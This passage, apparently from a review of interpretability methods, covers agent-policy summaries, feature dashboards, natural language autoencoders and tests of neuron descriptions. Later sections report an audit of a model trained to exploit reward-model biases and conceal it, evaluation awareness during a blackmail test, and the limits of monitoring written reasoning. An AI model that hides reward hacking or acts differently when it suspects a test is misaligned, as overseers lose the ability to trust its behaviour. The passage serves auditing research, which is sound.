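These scores are respectable, but the test was fairly easy. The experts had almost the same instructions as the language model, which would have led them to write about the same topics. The experts also judged the claims after watching two minutes of video, while the model had read 50 episodes. Admoni and colleagues conclude that there was minimal hallucination (invented content), but a precision of 0.84 means the claims missed about a sixth of the available marks.

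All three experts rejected outright the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The captions describe the agent's surroundings, so they may have mentioned walls often, but a mention of a wall doesn't show that the agent checked for it.

The full summary of the goal-directed agent, which Admoni and colleagues printed in 2025, has other problems. It refers to 70 episodes, although the log contained 50. The number may have come from the prompt, which mentions a limit of 70 steps. The summary also describes the agent's range of vision as limited and its decisions as "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision". The summary of the short-sighted agent makes nearly the same claim, although that agent's much narrower view was the main designed difference between the two agents. The prompt included an instruction for the model to work out the field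 of vision and a hint that the agent might see only part of the grid.

The 2026 version adds a comparison between claims and performance figures. For example, it cites a 93% success rate and short episodes as support for the claim that the goal-directed agent turns towards the nearest key or door. But an agent could do just as well by some other method. A direct test would use the logs to count how often the agent turned towards the nearest key.

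### What 192 people preferred, and what they could do

Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people online to compare SySLLM's text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and kept 192 after exclusions. The videos contained 20 highlights from 300 episodes.

In the first task, participants watched two minutes of full episodes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent. They then saw both summaries of that agent, in an order that varied between groups, and rated each on eight seven-point scales such as clarity, completeness and accuracy. The text summary scored higher on all eight, and 75.5% of participants preferred it when they had to choose. The average strength of preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference.

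The order of events favoured the text, because everyone had just watched the agent for two minutes and the text, unlike the highlights, offered something new. Participants even rated whether the summary gave insights that weren't apparent from the earlier video. The result therefore shows that people who have already watched an agent like having a written account as well. It is weaker evidence of whether they would choose text on its own.

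In the second task, each participant saw only one type of summary and had to match it to one of three 20-second videos of different agents. They did this once each for the goal-directed, random and short-sighted agents. Both groups did better than chance, and they did not differ significantly on any of the three questions (*p* = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). The ratios between the two groups' odds of a correct answer were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, where 1 means equal odds, so neither format did better on all three questions.

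These results don't prove that text and video are equally informative, because a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. The task may also have favoured the highlights, since it is easier to match a video to another video than to a paragraph, so the results may understate how useful the text was. The test was also easy, because picking out an agent that acts at random requires little understanding of a policy. Participants didn't have to predict what an agent would do in a new situation, unlike those in Lage and colleagues' study.

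The strong preference for text therefore doesn't show that it helped people understand the agents better. A developer choosing a format for a safety check would need to know how accurately people predict the agent's behaviour with each one. Choosing the format people prefer is also risky, because it may make them more confident without making them more accurate, and they may then stop checking too soon. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers (*p* = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

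### Descriptions of behaviour that sound like reasons

Some participants liked the text because they thought it gave the agent's reasons. One noticed that some of the agent's turns looked random in the video, and wrote, "The summary explains why." Another said the text revealed a "maze strategy to always turn right when it hits a wall".

But GPT-4 Turbo received only captions of what the agent observed and did, along with rewards and a description of the task. It had no access to the agent's network or its Q-values. It can therefore report that an agent usually turns right at walls, but any reason it gives is a guess. The agent may have learned to follow the wall on its right, or it may simply turn right whenever something blocks its way. An agent following the wall would turn into a gap on its right, while one that turns only when blocked would walk past. If the logs include no such gaps,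 they are consistent with both explanations.

The instructions for Crafter address this problem by telling the language model to describe the agent's consistent behaviour "rather than speculating on why it might do so". The instructions for MiniGrid ask for a detailed analysis of the agent's decision-making, which invites such speculation.

In 2025, Admoni and colleagues proposed linking each pattern in the text to clips that show it, partly to reduce the harm from invented claims. A viewer who read that an agent follows the right-hand wall could then watch it do so. The clips would need to include counterexamples, because a program that searches only for supporting moments could find some for almost any claim. The 2026 version still lists combining text and visuals as future work, and no test of it seems to have appeared. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*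 (Admoni, 2026), a summary of doctoral research, treats the faithfulness of language models' explanations as a separate strand of work alongside these textual summaries.

### Adding the agent's own estimates

Researchers have tested a different combination, which adds information from inside the agent. Septon and colleagues combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into parts:

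*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + …,

with one part for each kind of reward. A driving agent, for example, might have one part for speeding up, one for changing lanes and one for keeping to the right-hand lane. The agent learns the parts separately and chooses actions by their sum, so a bar chart of the parts shows numbers that the agent really uses. That makes it better evidence of the agent's reasons than a story written from its behaviour.

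The researchers tested four formats, using either HIGHLIGHTS or randomly sampled moments, each with or without bar charts. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritised. After exclusions, the driving study had 127 participants and a Pacman study had 159.

Bar charts significantly improved accuracy in both studies. Without them, HIGHLIGHTS beat random moments only in Pacman. When people had the bar charts, choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent had a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both bar charts and HIGHLIGHTS moments were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bar charts with random moments, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for random moments alone, but the confidence intervals of the top two overlap widely.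 In a similar case in Pacman, people were right 31% of the time with both and 30% with HIGHLIGHTS alone, so the bar charts added almost nothing.

The task suited the bar charts, which directly show what participants had to infer. The comparison also changed two things at once, since participants with bar charts saw still images while the others saw video. Septon and colleagues chose stills because an earlier study had found little benefit from adding saliency maps to summary videos, possibly because viewers struggled to read the maps on a moving picture.

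People's ratings barely reflected the improvement in accuracy. In the driving study, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the formats. In Pacman, people with bar charts were more accurate than those with HIGHLIGHTS alone, but all three explanation formats had average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39, compared with 4.93 for random moments alone. The SySLLM study found the opposite pattern, with preference rising without a measurable gain in performance.

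### Summarising several agents at once

A team of agents is harder to summarise, because each may have its own policy and see only its immediate surroundings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises what a team does in one episode as a diagram of tasks. Each point is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and arrows show which tasks came first. Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and robot 2 puts out a fire, and then they carry a victim together. Arrows lead from the rubble and the fire to the victim, but no arrow connects the rubble and the fire, because neither robot's record shows which came first.

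The program goes through each agent's list of completed tasks, adds a point for each new task and an arrow from the previous one, then removes redundant arrows. Boggess and colleagues proved that the resulting diagram includes every task and preserves the order in which each agent completed them. This guarantee covers only the recorded episode. In a search-and-rescue simulation with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so one diagram may not represent the policy well.

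A study with 20 people compared two kinds of summary. The new kind showed the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes as tables and lists of rules, rather than diagrams. The other was a set of flowcharts, one per agent. Participants answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to, and which tasks had to come first. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference. Although they learned their scores before rating the summaries, they rated the new ones significantly higher only for completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the flowcharts may have felt more familiar.

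Ratings and performance agreed in a second study, where 21 people received written answers to questions such as when certain robots complete a task. Answers from a new method separated conditions that must hold from those that may be needed, while the older method listed only definite conditions. People predicted the robots' behaviour more accurately with the new answers and rated those answers higher on all seven scales.

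## How are the features and states of language models described?

Language models work with text, so their exemplars are passages rather than photographs, and the pictures in a summary are mostly highlights and charts. Researchers put these on a feature dashboard, a page about one feature that usually includes a short label, text excerpts with highlights on the words where the feature is active, a histogram of the feature's activations, and a list of the output words that the feature makes more likely.

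### What a dashboard adds to a label

One neuron in LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images, could be labelled "doughnuts". Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) found in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* that it activates both on the parts of a photograph that show doughnuts and on the related words in the text. LLaVA processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it splits "doughnuts" into four. Highlighting shows which of the four activate the neuron and whether neighbouring words such as "frosted" and "plate" also do. If they do, the label "doughnuts" would be too narrow.

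The histogram shows how often the neuron reaches each activation level, which Xu and colleagues scale from 0 to 10. Suppose every excerpt near 10 is about doughnuts, but the far more common activations of 3 or 4 come from cakes, tyres and other round things. The label would then describe only the thin right-hand end of the histogram, and a reader would know to look at excerpts from the middle.

The output words describe what a neuron does, not what activates it. A program multiplies the neuron's output weights by the table that the model uses to score next tokens, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. For the Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and the author of a Gospel, this list should include "John", which the automated description left out.

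This calculation ignores what the later layers do. The Jacobian lens accounts for them by averaging, over many positions in real text, how changes in a middle layer affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that, in early results, discarding groups of positions that give poor readings helped the lens reveal the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

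Dashboards contain enough information for some practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and their output words, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

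### How a program writes the label

In the standard procedure, a program collects a feature's exemplars from a large body of text and marks the active tokens, for example with brackets. A language model then reads the marked passages and writes a sentence describing what the marked tokens have in common. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023, along with a test in which another model uses the sentence to predict the feature's activations.

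Activations on images need to be marked differently from those on text. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the text tokens with their activations as numbers, but covered each photograph with a layer that was most transparent over the active patches. They had first tried turning the patches into numbered codes, which failed because GPT-4o would have needed far more examples to learn what the codes meant.

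They also sorted LLaVA's 352,256 neurons by the kind of input that activates them. For each neuron, they took the 50 image-text pairs, out of about 23,000, that activated it most and checked whether it responded strongly to more than four image patches, more than two text tokens, or both. They call a neuron visual if it responds mainly to patches, textual if it responds mainly to tokens, and multimodal if it responds to both, like the doughnut neuron. The categories depend on these cut-offs, which the researchers chose. Multimodal neurons usually responded to the same concept in images and text, including activities such as walking and running. A dashboard that showed only text would omit the image patches that activate these neurons.

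### What activates a feature, and what the feature does

A description of a feature's inputs can't replace a description of its outputs. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) often found pairs of neurons that would get the same input description because they responded to the same tokens, but one raised the score of an output word and the other lowered it.

ADAG is a program that writes both kinds of description. It starts from an attribution graph, a map of the neurons that contributed to an answer and of the links between them. For each neuron, it computes two lists:

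input*ᵢ* = *x*ᵢ · ∂*m*/∂*x*ᵢ  and  output*ⱼ* = *m* · ∂*y*ⱼ/∂*m*,

where *m* is the neuron's activation, *x*ᵢ is an input token in numerical form and *y*ⱼ is the score of a possible output token. The first list estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the activation. The second estimates how much the activation contributed to each possible answer.

Ordinary dashboards show the tokens where a neuron is active, but the cause and effect of that activity may lie at other tokens. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. Effects can be distant too, since the first-layer neuron that contributed most to an output token had been active at an earlier position more than half of the time.

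A graph can contain hundreds of neurons, so ADAG groups those with similar roles. It compares each pair of neurons on both lists and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is low if either one is low. For example, if two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18, so ADAG will probably put them in different groups. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs under a standard grouping method.

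Language models then write an input description and an output description for each group. For comparison, Arora and colleagues asked an expert to describe eight hand-assembled groups. A language model used each description to predict the entries in the two lists, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. For inputs, the automated and expert descriptions scored nearly the same (0.774 and 0.779). For outputs, the automated descriptions scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. The automated descriptions had an advantage because they were the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score.

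Switching groups off gives more direct evidence. When Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. After the researchers switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off the group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". Both results fit the labels, although most groups had little effect when switched off alone.

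A second example shows how a label can mislead. A user in a hurry asks about some leftover pills, and the model gives harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, an increase consistent with the label, though about a fifth of the answers became incoherent. Switching off another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", reduced harmful answers to zero, though its label might also suggest an increase. ADAG uses a language model to merge a group's input and output descriptions into one short label, and a label like this no longer shows whether the group makes harmful answers more or less likely.

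### Descriptions from a neuron's weights

Descriptions based on excerpts depend on which texts researchers searched. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts instead from a neuron's weights, which do not change with the input text.

Their method, ROTATE, scores every token in the model's vocabulary against the weights. A neuron with one clear topic tends to give extreme scores to a few related tokens and unremarkable scores to the rest, a pattern that statisticians describe as high kurtosis. A neuron with several topics gives a flatter pattern. ROTATE therefore looks for a direction *v* near the original weights *w* that has a sharper pattern, by minimising

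−*λ* log(1 + *K*) + [1 − cos(*w*, *v*)],

where *K* is the kurtosis of the scores for *v*. The first term rewards a sharp pattern, and the second keeps *v* close to *w*. The program then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. If a neuron responded to both doughnuts and tyres, the program might find one direction for each.

ROTATE needs no text to find the directions, but it does need text to describe them. A language model receives the 50 highest-scoring tokens for a direction and the passages that activate it most, then writes a description. To test each description, a language model was given another prompt to write 40 passages that matched it and 40 that did not. The description passed if the matching passages activated the neuron significantly more. Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to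 49% of the descriptions of sparse autoencoder features matched to the same neurons.

Avrahamy and colleagues combined the descriptions of a neuron's directions. In head-to-head comparisons, these combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. This suggests that the usual excerpt-based description covers only part of what a neuron does. But the researchers chose layers where weights correspond well to vocabulary, and the method's advantage was smaller in an early layer.

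### Turning an activation into text and back

All these methods describe one component at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic try to put a model's whole state at one moment into words. They take all the activations at one layer for one token, a list of numbers *h*, and train two language models on it.

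The first, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only *z* and outputs its own list of numbers, *ĥ*. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. Training reduces the average reconstruction error,

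*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through its choice of words. It writes several explanations for each *h*, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − *L*/*E*, where *E* is the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess had an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor had an error of 0.15, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Their finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

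### Why the reward doesn't guarantee readable or true text

This training favours informative text because the text is the reconstructor's only input. If *h* reflects a poem about a rabbit, an explanation that leaves out the rabbit should give a worse reconstruction. But the formula doesn't require the text to be in English, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

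To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of text passages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each passage. After this training alone, the models explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting far from its starting style. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, since they contain one model's guesses about another.

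They also checked for a hidden code by altering finished explanations. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the reconstructor's accuracy only slightly, so most of the information is in their ordinary meaning. The writing still got steadily worse during training.

It is harder to ensure that the explanations are true. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The researchers deleted individual claims from explanations to see how much each one helped the reconstructor. True claims helped most, but false claims related to the passage helped more than unrelated ones. Training can therefore reward an invented detail if it indicates the right subject. The effects were too noisy for the researchers to identify which claims in a given explanation were false.

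The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant through training. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. A reader can check claims about the text against the text, but has no such check for claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can add plausible guesses to whatever *h* contains.

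An alternative is to train a model to answer specific questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%, and that the answers also contained made-up claims stated confidently. They prefer unprompted explanations as evidence because a question such as "Does the model represent this user as Russian?" suggests a plausible answer.

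### Testing the explanations

The researchers built five tests around information that an activation could be expected to contain, such as a user's occupation when it could be inferred from the text. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that training makes the explanations more informative, but not that the explanations reveal anything a reader couldn't learn from the text.

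Researchers can test cause and effect by editing an explanation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model used the new rhyme in about half of the attempts, and some of the lines were odd. However, the edited text contained "mouse", so the change may simply have made that word more likely.

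A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation increased odd answers more than a random change to the activations did. Neither word names a number, so this is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

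### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

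They examined five such conversations, each with a different language. Before the answer began, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language it would be in and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. That discovery is stronger evidence than the explanations because it doesn't depend on the verbaliser.

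In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool that the model had to use. The tool returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive the user. The evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from the explanations, not the attribution graph.

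### An auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the method helps an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it did so.

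An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the target model and wrote a report. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the target had learned of these biases and was exploiting them, not just that the target favored chocolate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an agent with the new method but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the method, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

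This is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. The method did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agent found. It mainly helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already noticed to the underlying motive. When the agent could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the explanations added nothing.

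The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from a system trained at a layer near the middle of the target mentioned reward models, while those from a system trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. Because the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, its own weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents. A successful audit therefore doesn't show whether a clue came from the activation or from the verbaliser. That may not matter to an auditor, since either would expose the planted motive, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the target was representing at that moment.

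### From one reading to a general claim

A feature dashboard collects many inputs for one feature, so it summarises something the model has learned. A natural language autoencoder gives a local explanation, which describes many things at once but only for one token in one text. For example, finding that the model represents one user as Russian does not show how it represents other users.

Many readings can support a general claim if researchers choose the inputs and decide what to count before they look at the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to doing this in their study of evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. It never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario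 designed to manipulate me".

To find out how common this was, the researchers took readings at 50 random tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any reading referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's written output contained no mention of being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for a well-known coding benchmark and 16% for a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% for conversations with ordinary users who had allowed training on their data.

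The comparison with ordinary conversations is essential because the method flags a conversation if any one of its 50 readings is positive, which turns a small error rate per reading into a much larger one per conversation. If one reading in 1,000 were a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Among 50 conversations from Anthropic's own use of its coding assistant, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Taking more readings from the same 50 conversations would not narrow it much, because readings from one conversation tend to resemble each other.

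A larger sample doesn't correct errors that the verbaliser makes consistently. If the verbaliser tended to describe any exam-like question as a test, thousands of readings would repeat the mistake. The researchers therefore checked whether the readings changed when they altered the model's activations or its prompts. In all six evaluations where they tried it, the rate rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the activations, and fell when they subtracted it. They also rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

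These results support claims that one set of conversations produces more signs of evaluation awareness than another, but not a claim that the model believes it is being tested 26% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against interpreting the rates this way. In the blackmail test, the readings flagged fewer conversations than the model's own written statements did, apparently because the 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where the model mentioned a test.

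Each reading requires the verbaliser to generate about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to read every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. A sample may miss a brief but important state, and researchers who choose tokens by hand may find only what they expected.

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards this kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully decomposing networks into understandable parts and now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only its written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to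 improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

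## How is a description tested against the network?

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 photographs through a classifier. A hundred of them contain dogs, and one feature is active on exactly ten, all showing dogs in snow. A program describes the feature as "dog". This description fits all ten photographs, so someone who looks only at those will find nothing wrong. But someone who uses it to predict when the feature is active will be wrong about 90 of the 100 photographs of dogs.

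Recall is the share of the feature's activating inputs that a description fits. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 photographs for which the description correctly predicts whether the feature is active.

| Description | Photographs it fits | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
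|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 91% |
| dog in snow | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| husky in snow | 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 99.4% |

A vague description has low precision, and a narrow one has low recall. Accuracy is almost useless for a feature this rare, because even "zebra", which fits none of the photographs, would be 99% accurate.

The most common test with people is to ask them whether a phrase fits a unit's strongest exemplars. People judged the labels from Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect in roughly this way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this amounts to measuring only recall, which rewards vague descriptions. If the exemplars all showed dogs, "dog" and "animal" would both get full marks.

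### Predicting activations from the description

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested descriptions of neurons with a method called simulation. GPT-4 read a description and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of several passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, with a maximum of 1. They described about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, and about 1,700 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8.

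Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample might contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore used five passages that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. With this mix, a vague description is hard to detect. In the dog example, a test with five of the snow photographs and five random ones would show that the description "dog" is too vague only if a random photograph showed a dog without snow, and there is a 62% chance that none would.

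Testing a description on random passages misses errors more often when they involve rarer things. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but so few passages mention 2001 that a random sample of five will almost never include one, so the description will usually get a perfect score.

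Huang and colleagues retested 300 of the 1,700 high-scoring descriptions. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. F1 was zero when they paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions did contain information, but they were often wrong. For example, one neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

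These were the best-scoring 0.6% of descriptions. Within this group, the original scores had almost no relation to F1 (a correlation of −0.1). This is partly expected, because all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1, but it means nobody could have used them to pick the most reliable descriptions.

Some errors depend on how one reads the description. More than 30% of the descriptions in the OpenAI collection contain the phrase "related to". A description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language, although fewer people could read them.

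### Sorting inputs, and the shortcuts in the test data

Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use simpler tests in which a language model gives yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some marked tokens, and the model predicts whether they match the description.

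Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a program can do very well at fuzzing by counting the marked tokens, without reading the description or the text. Chen examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature dashboards. In passages that activate a feature, Neuronpedia's code marks only the tokens with fairly strong activation, 1.9 on average for features of the small language model GPT-2. In inactive passages, it marks a fixed number of arbitrary tokens, based on how many tokens in the activating passages are active at all, however weakly. That number is therefore usually larger, 3.6 on average.

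Chen's rule gives the answer "no" when a passage has exactly that fixed number of marks and "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the descriptions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages. Chen had to supply the fixed number, but a second version of the rule, which set a cut-off using the marks themselves, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of features from another model, Gemma 2, the comparison between the second version and the language models was inconclusive.

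Simulation tests can contain similar clues. Neuronpedia cuts each stored passage around its most active token, so that token is in the centre 91.3% of the time. Predicting activity only at the centre, without using a description, gives a correlation of 0.732. OpenAI's released files list the five strongly activating passages first. A rule that used only this order scored 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160.

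The presence of a clue in the data doesn't show that language models used it. Chen checked two models and found that neither followed the number of marks, although one may have been influenced by whether the centre token was marked. Removing the clues given by the marks didn't change the score of the one model tested that way. Chen also cut passages at random points, which removed the clue given by the peak's position, and gave them to Jev, a commercial scoring model. Jev's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average when it had the right description and at 0.013 when it had another feature's.

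Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data is a poor measure of a description's quality, but that published rankings of features have not been shown to be wrong. The risk of a misleading score is greater for a model trained on such data. A small model that Chen trained without any descriptions scored 83% as high as the same model trained with them. Chen recommends publishing each score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the description, so that readers can see how much the description adds.

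### Generating images from the description

Another family of tests makes new inputs. *CoSy*, the benchmark on which LINE did well, compares a unit's activations on images generated from its description with those on control photographs. Besides AUC, the probability that a generated image outscores a control one, it measures the mean activation difference,

(mean for generated images − mean for control images) / *σ*,

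where *σ* is the standard deviation of the control activations.

*CoSy* checks its method on output units, whose correct descriptions are the names of their classes. For a version of ResNet, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a mean difference of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for random class names. The benchmark therefore easily separates correct descriptions from unrelated ones.

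A test based on generated images is worse at catching a description that is too narrow. If a generator draws huskies in snow, every picture will activate the feature in the dog example, and the score will be close to perfect. The test leaves out the six other dogs in snow. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that all such tests have this weakness, because the images come only from the description. A tester can compensate by also checking whether the description fits the real exemplars, which measures recall.

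### A generative test on monkey neurons

Neuroscientists have used the same kind of test on brain cells. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in the macaque visual areas V1, which responds to simple properties such as the angle of an edge, and V4, which responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture. They worked with digital twins, networks fitted to predict each neuron's recorded responses.

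The twins predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs. For each neuron, Gemini 3.0 Pro read detailed captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and described what they shared. An image generator drew new pictures from the description. Because descriptions specify size, position and angle poorly, a program then shifted, scaled and rotated each picture to find the version with the highest predicted response.

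For 96.1% of the 205 neurons in V4, the best picture produced a response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural photographs. Random photographs, adjusted in the same way, did so for only 8.8% of neurons. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the figures were 84.4% and 0%. The researchers also wrote descriptions of what suppressed 166 of the neurons. Pictures made from these descriptions pushed the responses of 97.6% of those neurons below the 5th percentile, compared with 13.3% for random photographs.

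All these responses came from the fitted model, not from monkeys shown the generated pictures. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons that the twins predicted reasonably well, which was 52% of those recorded in V4. They warn that nearly every stage relied on models trained on similar photographs, so the results may not hold for very different images. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the random photographs used for comparison went through the same twins.

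The test is also lenient, because it counts only the best picture for each neuron and because a narrow description would score well, for the same reason as in *CoSy*. The 96.1% therefore shows that the descriptions are good enough to produce at least one strongly activating picture, according to the model, but not that they cover everything that activates a neuron.

In V1, descriptions of activating features also succeeded for 96.1% of neurons, but those of suppressing features did for only 56.6%, compared with 23.5% for random photographs. Lad and colleagues suggest that words may be too coarse for exact angles and fine patterns, or that image generators may draw them badly, but they couldn't tell which.

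### Testing the scores themselves

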